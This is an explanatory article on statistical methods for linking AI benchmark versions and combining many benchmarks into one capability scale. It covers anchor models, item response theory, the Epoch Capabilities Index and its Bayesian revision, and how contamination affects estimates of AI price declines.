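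Smaller departures from a slope of 1 still matter, because a slope of 1.1 would turn a factor of 16 into a factor of 21. Detecting that slope would take about 31 shared systems for METR's test and 23 for the MMLU pair, if the scatter and the spread of scores stayed the same. The log-odds slope of 0.976 is therefore weak evidence that MMLU-Pro merely shifts the scale. Its interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so a stretch or squeeze of 15% would also fit the data.

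By the same formula, choosing anchors with widely spread scores lowers the standard error. Doubling the spread lowers it as much as using four times as many anchors. With twice the spread, about ten anchors would give the same precision as METR's 31.

### Choosing anchors

Putting half the anchors at each end of the scale gives the most precise slope, but a more even spread is safer because it can show whether the line bends in the middle. METR's seven models leave a gap between 8.5 and 56 minutes, where a bend could go unnoticed. Organisers also shouldn't extend a link beyond its anchors or into a range where the test itself is unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

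Anchors should come from several developers, as the GPT-4 family illustrates, and should include open-weight models, because a company can withdraw a commercial model at any time. METR ran o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on the new tasks before those models were withdrawn, but had to use the old software. It had tested several open-weight models on version 1.0, including some DeepSeek and Qwen models, but none of the seven models in its comparison table is open-weight.

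If the protocol changes along with the questions, evaluators should run some systems on the old questions under both protocols. METR did this with five models. When only the software changed, GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 56 to 59. METR could then attribute most of the overall change to the new tasks and random noise. It also ran three models on the new tasks with both kinds of software and found only minor differences.

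The shared systems, or anchors, also have to stay the same over time, so each needs a fixed, dated version. Unchanged models can similarly serve as references for Chatbot Arena's voters.

### Anchors that have leaked

A shared system can distort the link between two versions if its developer tuned it to one of them. Suppose the new version is ten points harder for every system, so that three untuned shared systems would score 60, 70 and 80 on the old version and 50, 60 and 70 on the new one. If the best of them had memorised some old questions and scored 90 instead of 80 on the old version, the slope of the line fitted to predict new scores from old ones would fall from 1 to 0.64. An untuned system scored only on the old version, with a score of 80, would then be assigned 64 on the new version instead of 70.

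If all three anchors had gained ten points this way, their scores would lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1, and the honest system would get 60. A close fit therefore does not show that the anchors' scores are free of such gains.

Shared questions have a related weakness. They have to stay unchanged, so their answers have time to leak. In the earlier example, the newer systems scored 65% on the shared questions and the old ones scored 50%. If leaked answers explained that 15-point difference, the newer systems would be no better than the old ones, and the new version of the benchmark would be no harder than the old version. Keeping the shared questions private reduces this risk.

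Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, describe how the Duolingo English Test screens its shared questions. A program fits a provisional link, removes the worst-fitting 10% of the questions, and refits the link, repeating this up to five times. The final fit gives less weight to any remaining outliers. This works if only a minority of the questions are unreliable. If most have leaked, the ones that haven't look like the outliers, and the program may remove them.

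A system's result can depend heavily on public tasks even if the system never trained on them. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. METR found that leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but cut that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks. The drop came mainly from a few optimisation tasks, which the model seems to be unusually good at. Using the model as an anchor could still distort the link between two versions of a benchmark if their mix of tasks differs.

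### Item banks that grow

Instead of replacing a whole test, organisers can add questions to a bank and link each new batch to what is already there. They usually do this with item response theory, which also underlies some scales that combine many benchmarks. In a simple version, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k_i(\theta - d_i)}}$$

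where $d_i$ is the question's difficulty and $k_i$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If models that the existing questions place at $\theta = 1$ get a new question right half the time, its difficulty is 1.

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, use a version with several abilities to add whole datasets to a benchmark suite:

1. They estimate the properties of the first dataset's questions from the answers of a set of reference models.
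2. They choose a small, varied group of these questions as anchors and fix their estimated properties permanently.
3. When a new dataset arrives, they estimate its questions' properties without changing those of the existing anchors, and then choose anchors from it too.
4. A new model answers only the anchors, and the program predicts its score on the full suite.

Fixing the old values keeps the scale from moving, so nobody has to run earlier models on the new questions. In tests on about 400 models, the predictions with 100 anchor questions per dataset were within two to three points of the full scores. On six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the method had a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for a random sample of 100 questions. On MMLU's 57 subjects, both reached 0.98.

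Choosing the questions that separate models most sharply made the predictions much worse, because these questions cluster in a narrow range. The method also needed around 100 reference models to make reliable predictions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and its results were unstable with 25. Habba and colleagues simulated growth by adding existing datasets in random order, so their tests did not include the leaks and changes in training that accumulate over years of real use.

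Shared systems can also link the parts of a question bank. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, split large benchmarks into subsets because analysing every question at once would have taken too much computing. Each subset had its own difficulty scale. Because the same models had answered every question, the researchers could align the scales by matching means and standard deviations, as linear equating does.

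Each link adds some error, and a question bank that grows for years may need many links. Jewsbury and colleagues carry this error forward by repeating the link for 200 plausible sets of question properties instead of using one best estimate. When they analysed four quarters of data separately and combined them, the resulting difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.998 with those from analysing the whole year at once. But each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test-takers, and AI benchmarks test far fewer models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks, the methods able to handle large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed.

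Linking is also harder when a new model is better than every reference model. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes generating questions that the new model passes about half the time, and placing them on the old scale by having a fixed panel of nine reference models attempt them. This works if the new model is only slightly ahead. If the best panel member is two units behind on the log-odds scale, it will pass these questions about 12% of the time, and at four units behind, about 2%. The panel's answers then give little information about how hard the questions are, so organisers have to add stronger models to the panel before the gap gets that wide.

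## Placing many benchmarks on one scale

Models tested on more than one benchmark can link dozens of unrelated benchmarks, as well as two versions of the same one. If enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, an analyst can estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on the same scale. The scale can outlast any single benchmark because newer, harder ones extend it after an old one saturates. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI launched in 2025.

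### The curve behind the index

The ECI applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so its S-shaped curve gives the share of a benchmark that a model should get right. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

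Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI of abstract puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

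The last row follows from the formula. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so $\alpha(C-D) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and a score of 20% gives $-1.39$. The two scores therefore differ by $2.77/\alpha$ in $C-D$.

ARC-AGI therefore separates models better near 145 but is less useful further away. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. At that level the formula gives 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML. A model at 170 would get 99.4% and 88%, so the two models' ARC-AGI scores would barely differ. The index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks to measure the best models.

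### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose model P took only test X, model Q took only test Y, and both scored 50%. A third model, R, took both tests and scored 80% on X and 20% on Y. If the two tests have the same slope, R's results are enough to compare P with Q. R's odds of a right answer are 4 to 1 on X and 1 to 4 on Y, so Y is harder by a factor of 16. Q has even odds on Y, so it should have odds of 16 to 1 on X, or a score of about 94%. P should score about 6% on Y, so Q is far more capable than P despite their equal scores.

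Real benchmarks differ in slope, so each new one adds two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope. The analyst needs at least two shared models of different capability to work them out, and more if the scores are noisy. Scores near 0 or 100% contribute little, since they don't show how far a model is below or above the benchmark's level. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

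Even with plenty of overlap, the scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves every expected score the same, because the differences between them don't change. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the expected scores the same. Epoch AI therefore has to fix two values, much as a thermometer's designer might choose numbers for the freezing and boiling points of water. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130.

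Since these two models' scores are fixed, they carry no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If new results showed that GPT-5 was better than it had seemed, its score would stay at 150 and other models' scores would change.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's ECI can shift even if the model isn't retested, because each update refits all the data together. It adds that Epoch AI may revisit the two fixed values. Unlike the Intelligence Index, which changes abruptly at each numbered version, the ECI can change a little with every update, so anyone who quotes an ECI should also give the date.

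### The founding paper and its checks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, run under consistent conditions, and others from outside sources whose protocols varied. A least-squares fit then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Google DeepMind, whose models are in the index, funded the paper and supplied two of its five authors. Epoch AI says in its *Overview* that the index itself is an independent product, and links to its code.

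Ho and colleagues first checked that the ranking matched users' experience, for example by placing GPT-5 above o3. Almost any sensible method would pass that check. For a harder one, they fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median across the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models.

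This is fair evidence that combining benchmarks adds information. It is weaker evidence that the scale measures the right thing, because newer models are better at almost everything, so any two reasonable measures of progress will rise together.

Ho and colleagues also compared each model's actual scores with those the formula predicted. The predictions explained, on average, 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. They think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

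The formula also assumes that scores can range from 0 to 100%, but guessing gives about 25% on a four-option test, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's recorded answers are wrong and its slope is 0.21. A model that solves every problem then scores about 90%, which the curve places only 10.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable the model is.

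The main finding was that the best models' capability had risen in roughly a straight line over time, although the program was not given release dates. The rate was 0.55 of the paper's original units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Based on the paper's figures for the two fixed models, this is about 13 to 16 ECI points a year, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. The ten best models were within 0.2 units of one another, which is about four months of progress.

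Epoch AI has called the work "just an early attempt" and said that more is needed, including better ways to test models under the same conditions.

### The Bayesian revision and perfect scores

In 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares method with a Bayesian one. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The new method produces thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores. A model's published ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its interval covers the middle 90% of those values.

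To compare two models, an analyst can count the share of sets in which one is more capable than the other. This is better than checking whether their intervals overlap, because an error in the program's estimates for a benchmark that both models took shifts both models' capability estimates in the same direction and may not change which is ahead.

The revision also estimates a separate amount of noise for each benchmark. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of scores around an expected score of 50%, then around an expected score of $\mu$ it is

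$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With a $\sigma_b$ of 10 percentage points, the noise is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%.

Epoch AI models the noise in scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so the program first changes scores of 1 to 0.999 and scores of 0 to 0.001. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on how the program adjusts perfect scores.

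If a model gets everything right on a benchmark with a $\sigma_b$ of 0.1, the data give no reason to record its score as 0.999 rather than 0.9999. Yet under the formulas, the higher value would be about nine times stronger as evidence that the model's expected score is 99% and not 95%. Those two expected scores are about 8 ECI points apart on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and about 21 points apart on one with WeirdML's.

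The model's other results limit the distortion from a perfect score, and the rule requiring four scores between 10% and 90% guarantees that some of those results are informative. But strong models are the most likely to have perfect scores, and readers care most about their positions. Epoch AI could instead model the number of right answers directly, which would account for a perfect score on 50 questions being weaker evidence than one on 5,000. It would then need the number of questions for every benchmark, and would still have to allow for differences in protocol.

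### The Progress Index and a method for near-duplicates

The Progress Index that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 works on a similar principle. The firm's *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the firm's own evaluations. For a model with several effort settings, the charts show the highest-scoring setting. The firm says the scale stays consistent over time, so that "models released years apart can be compared".

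These descriptions don't give the equation, the fixed points or the treatment of perfect scores, so outsiders can't tell from them whether Tim H's objection applies to the Progress Index. For the ECI, anyone can rerun the code with a different clipping value.

The Progress Index probably has more complete data, because a single firm runs the tests. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) used a snapshot of Artificial Analysis results that contained 64% of the possible scores for 605 model settings on 14 benchmarks. They also collected 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks, but these made up only 10% of the possible scores.

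Lin and Lin were mainly interested in how to use a large collection without letting near-duplicates dominate it. If developers report results on five similar coding tests and one test of medical knowledge, a method that weights benchmarks equally will mostly measure coding. Lin and Lin place all the benchmarks on a common scale with S-shaped curves, as the ECI does, and then give each benchmark the weight

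$$u_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j k(d_{ij})}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ measures how different the written descriptions of benchmarks $i$ and $j$ are, and $k$ falls from 1 for identical descriptions towards 0 for very different ones. The sum includes the benchmark itself, so a benchmark unlike any other has a weight of 1, while two with identical descriptions have a weight of 1/2 each.

In one test, adding extra copies of existing benchmarks moved models by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with the new weights. In a separate test, expanding the collection from ten selected benchmarks to the full set raised the average correlation with rankings on held-out benchmarks from 0.80 to 0.84.

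The weights made no clear difference to those predictions. They keep a ranking from being skewed by a collection that has too many tests of one skill, but they don't otherwise make it more accurate. They can also give a skill too little weight when models report different tests from a group of similar ones. If a model reports only one of five such tests, the skill gets a fifth of its intended weight for that model. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks it reports.

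### One ability or several

All these scales summarise a model in a single number, and Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can capture a model's abilities. In their results, for example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

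A model's position on the scale can depend on which benchmarks were used to test it. Suppose a model has a capability of 155 in coding and 145 in handling images. If all benchmarks are equally informative, its ECI would be about 152.5 with three coding benchmarks and one image benchmark, but about 147.5 with one coding benchmark and three image benchmarks. When the ECI was new, a five-point gap corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

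The usual argument for a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so one number predicts most scores fairly well. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built such a scale from 4,605 scores for 782 models to study AI prices. The median rank correlation between pairs of the ten benchmarks that linked older models to newer ones was 0.81. But the other results overlapped too little to show whether the remaining differences reflected a second ability.

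Zhu also estimated capability within each of five benchmarks that had question-level results, and compared these estimates with the overall scale. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10. A model's position on the overall scale is therefore a poor predictor of some narrow skills.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which helps readers who care about one of those fields. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* separates progress much further, into 18 dimensions, and reports steady, almost linear improvement on every one it could observe. Its tests are text-only and contain no questions above the fifth level of difficulty, so they are less informative about the strongest models. A single number seems to lose little information about the general direction of progress, but it loses more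 when two leading models have different strengths.

### How far apart two models are

People often use these scales to say how much better one model is than another, or whether progress has sped up. Both uses require equal distances on the scale to mean equal gains in capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal distances don't mean this, because the spacing comes from the curve the analyst chose.

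The ECI's curve makes an improvement from 27% to 50% on any benchmark count for as many points as one from 88% to 95% on the same benchmark. If we replace each capability $C$ by $h(C)$ and each difficulty $D$ by $h(D)$, where $h$ is any increasing function, and redraw the benchmarks' curves to match, every predicted score and the order of the models stay the same, but the distances between models can change by any amount. The scores therefore determine the spacing only if all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, apart from their position and slope.

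Scores on real benchmarks may not follow an S-shaped curve. For example, if half the questions are easy and half are extremely hard, models will quickly reach 50% and then stay there through a long period of real improvement. Fitting a single S-shaped curve would make this look like a period of little progress, unless results on other benchmarks corrected the estimate.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the change around April 2024. It cites METR's time horizons as consistent with this, since their growth sped up by 40% around October 2024. Whether capability itself accelerated depends on how much capability each ECI point represents. If a point now represents half the gain that it did in 2023, capability did not accelerate.

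The essay also suggests that the agreement with METR could come from a shared flaw in measurement. Designers target their benchmarks at current models, so a change in the models can affect several benchmarks at once. If real progress slowed but new benchmarks became better at separating models of similar capability, scores on those benchmarks would still rise quickly.

The ECI partly answers the objection about how people design benchmarks, because it estimates each benchmark's slope. A rise from 20% to 80% counts for about 13 points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML, so a benchmark that covers a narrower range of capability adds fewer points. As the essay notes, this correction depends on the benchmarks having curves of the same shape. The objection is therefore a reason to check that assumption by running wide ranges of old and new models on the same tests.

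Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. For example, if five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, then linear growth in the ECI means exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. The essay describes the graphs of ECI and time horizon over time as much the same, apart from the vertical axis.

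It also concedes that a different choice of curve would probably alter small gaps between models more than the overall trend. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks on the same index, so most of what its graphs show would remain if ranks replaced the scores. Claims about the size of a particular jump have much less support.

### Tuned scores and the price of AI

None of these methods can recover a model's true ability from scores that developers have inflated. The *FAQ* says that optimising for particular benchmarks can lead Epoch AI to overestimate some models, and that developers may report only their best results. Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this second problem because they include poor results as well as good ones.

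In Zhu's data, which came from Epoch AI's collection, developers still reported 26% of all scores themselves, and 40% of those on the ten linking benchmarks, where such scores matter most. If one developer tunes a model to one benchmark, that model is placed somewhat too high on the scale. If most newer models have seen a benchmark's questions, the benchmark can distort the distances between generations of models without changing their order.

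Zhu's study measured what such a distortion could do. It asked how fast AI was getting cheaper between January 2025 and July 2026. Following the price of each existing model gives a fall of only 0.07 a year in the logarithm of the price, or about 7%. This misses most of the change, because developers tend to leave old prices alone and release better models at similar prices. Zhu instead estimated how the list price of a given level of capability changed:

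$$\log(\text{price}) = a + \beta\,\theta + \delta_t + \text{error}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's capability, $\beta$ is how much the log price rises with each unit of capability, and $\delta_t$ is the price level in month $t$ for a model of fixed capability. From one month to the next, the price level changes by

$$\text{change in average log price} - \beta \times \text{change in average capability}$$

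The equation uses distances on the capability scale, so it can give a wrong answer even if every model is in the right order. For example, if three models priced at $1, $2 and $4 have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2, each unit of capability doubles the price. If a revised scale puts them at 0, 1.8 and 2, the order is the same, but the price on the best-fitting line rises by a factor of only 1.77 per unit.

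Zhu checked whether the linking benchmarks worked differently for models of equal capability released in different years, as they might if newer models had trained on the questions. Of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test this way, six did. This is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, since models from different years also differ in other ways.

Zhu then removed the six benchmarks and re-estimated the whole scale. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998 across 496 models, but prices fell much more slowly on the new scale. The table gives the annual fall in log price under three ways of handling uncertainty about capability, with 95% intervals for the difference.

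| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten benchmarks | Six removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the average of similar models | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Use random draws from the plausible range | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

The fall in the top row shrinks from about 59% a year on the old scale to about 32% on the new one. Average capability rose by nearly the same amount on both scales, 1.48 standard deviations on the old one and 1.55 on the new one. But the median $\beta$ fell from 1.00 to 0.48, so the same gain in capability had about half the effect.

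Zhu had chosen the random draws in advance, and under that treatment the difference could be zero. But the draws ignore information about prices, which biases $\beta$ towards zero and hides some of the effect. Zhu doesn't claim to know which treatment is right.

Removing six of ten linking benchmarks would probably disturb any scale somewhat, even if nobody had trained on them. The experiment therefore shows how much the price index depends on those six, but not that contamination caused the change. The ECI estimates all its benchmarks together instead of fixing ten first, so the effect on it might be larger or smaller. Zhu's scale and the ECI rank models similarly, with a correlation of 0.93 across 504 models, but given the 0.998 result, this is weak evidence that the two have the same spacing.

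Clipping had far less effect on the price index. Halving the amount by which Zhu moved perfect scores below 100% changed the annual fall only from 0.50 to 0.49, though this tests the average trend, not the position of any one model. The direction of the main result was also the same in all six combinations in the table, with a central estimate at least four times the fall found by following existing models' prices.

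Some questions about price can be answered using only the order of the models. Artificial Analysis, for example, tracks the price of models that reach set levels on its Progress Index. Finding the cheapest model above a level only requires knowing which models reach it, so stretching the scale makes no difference if the same models still qualify. Zhu tried a version of this, using the median and 75th percentile of model capability in January 2025 as the levels. The log of the lowest price fell by 0.46 a year among models above the median and by 0.84 a year among those above the 75th percentile.
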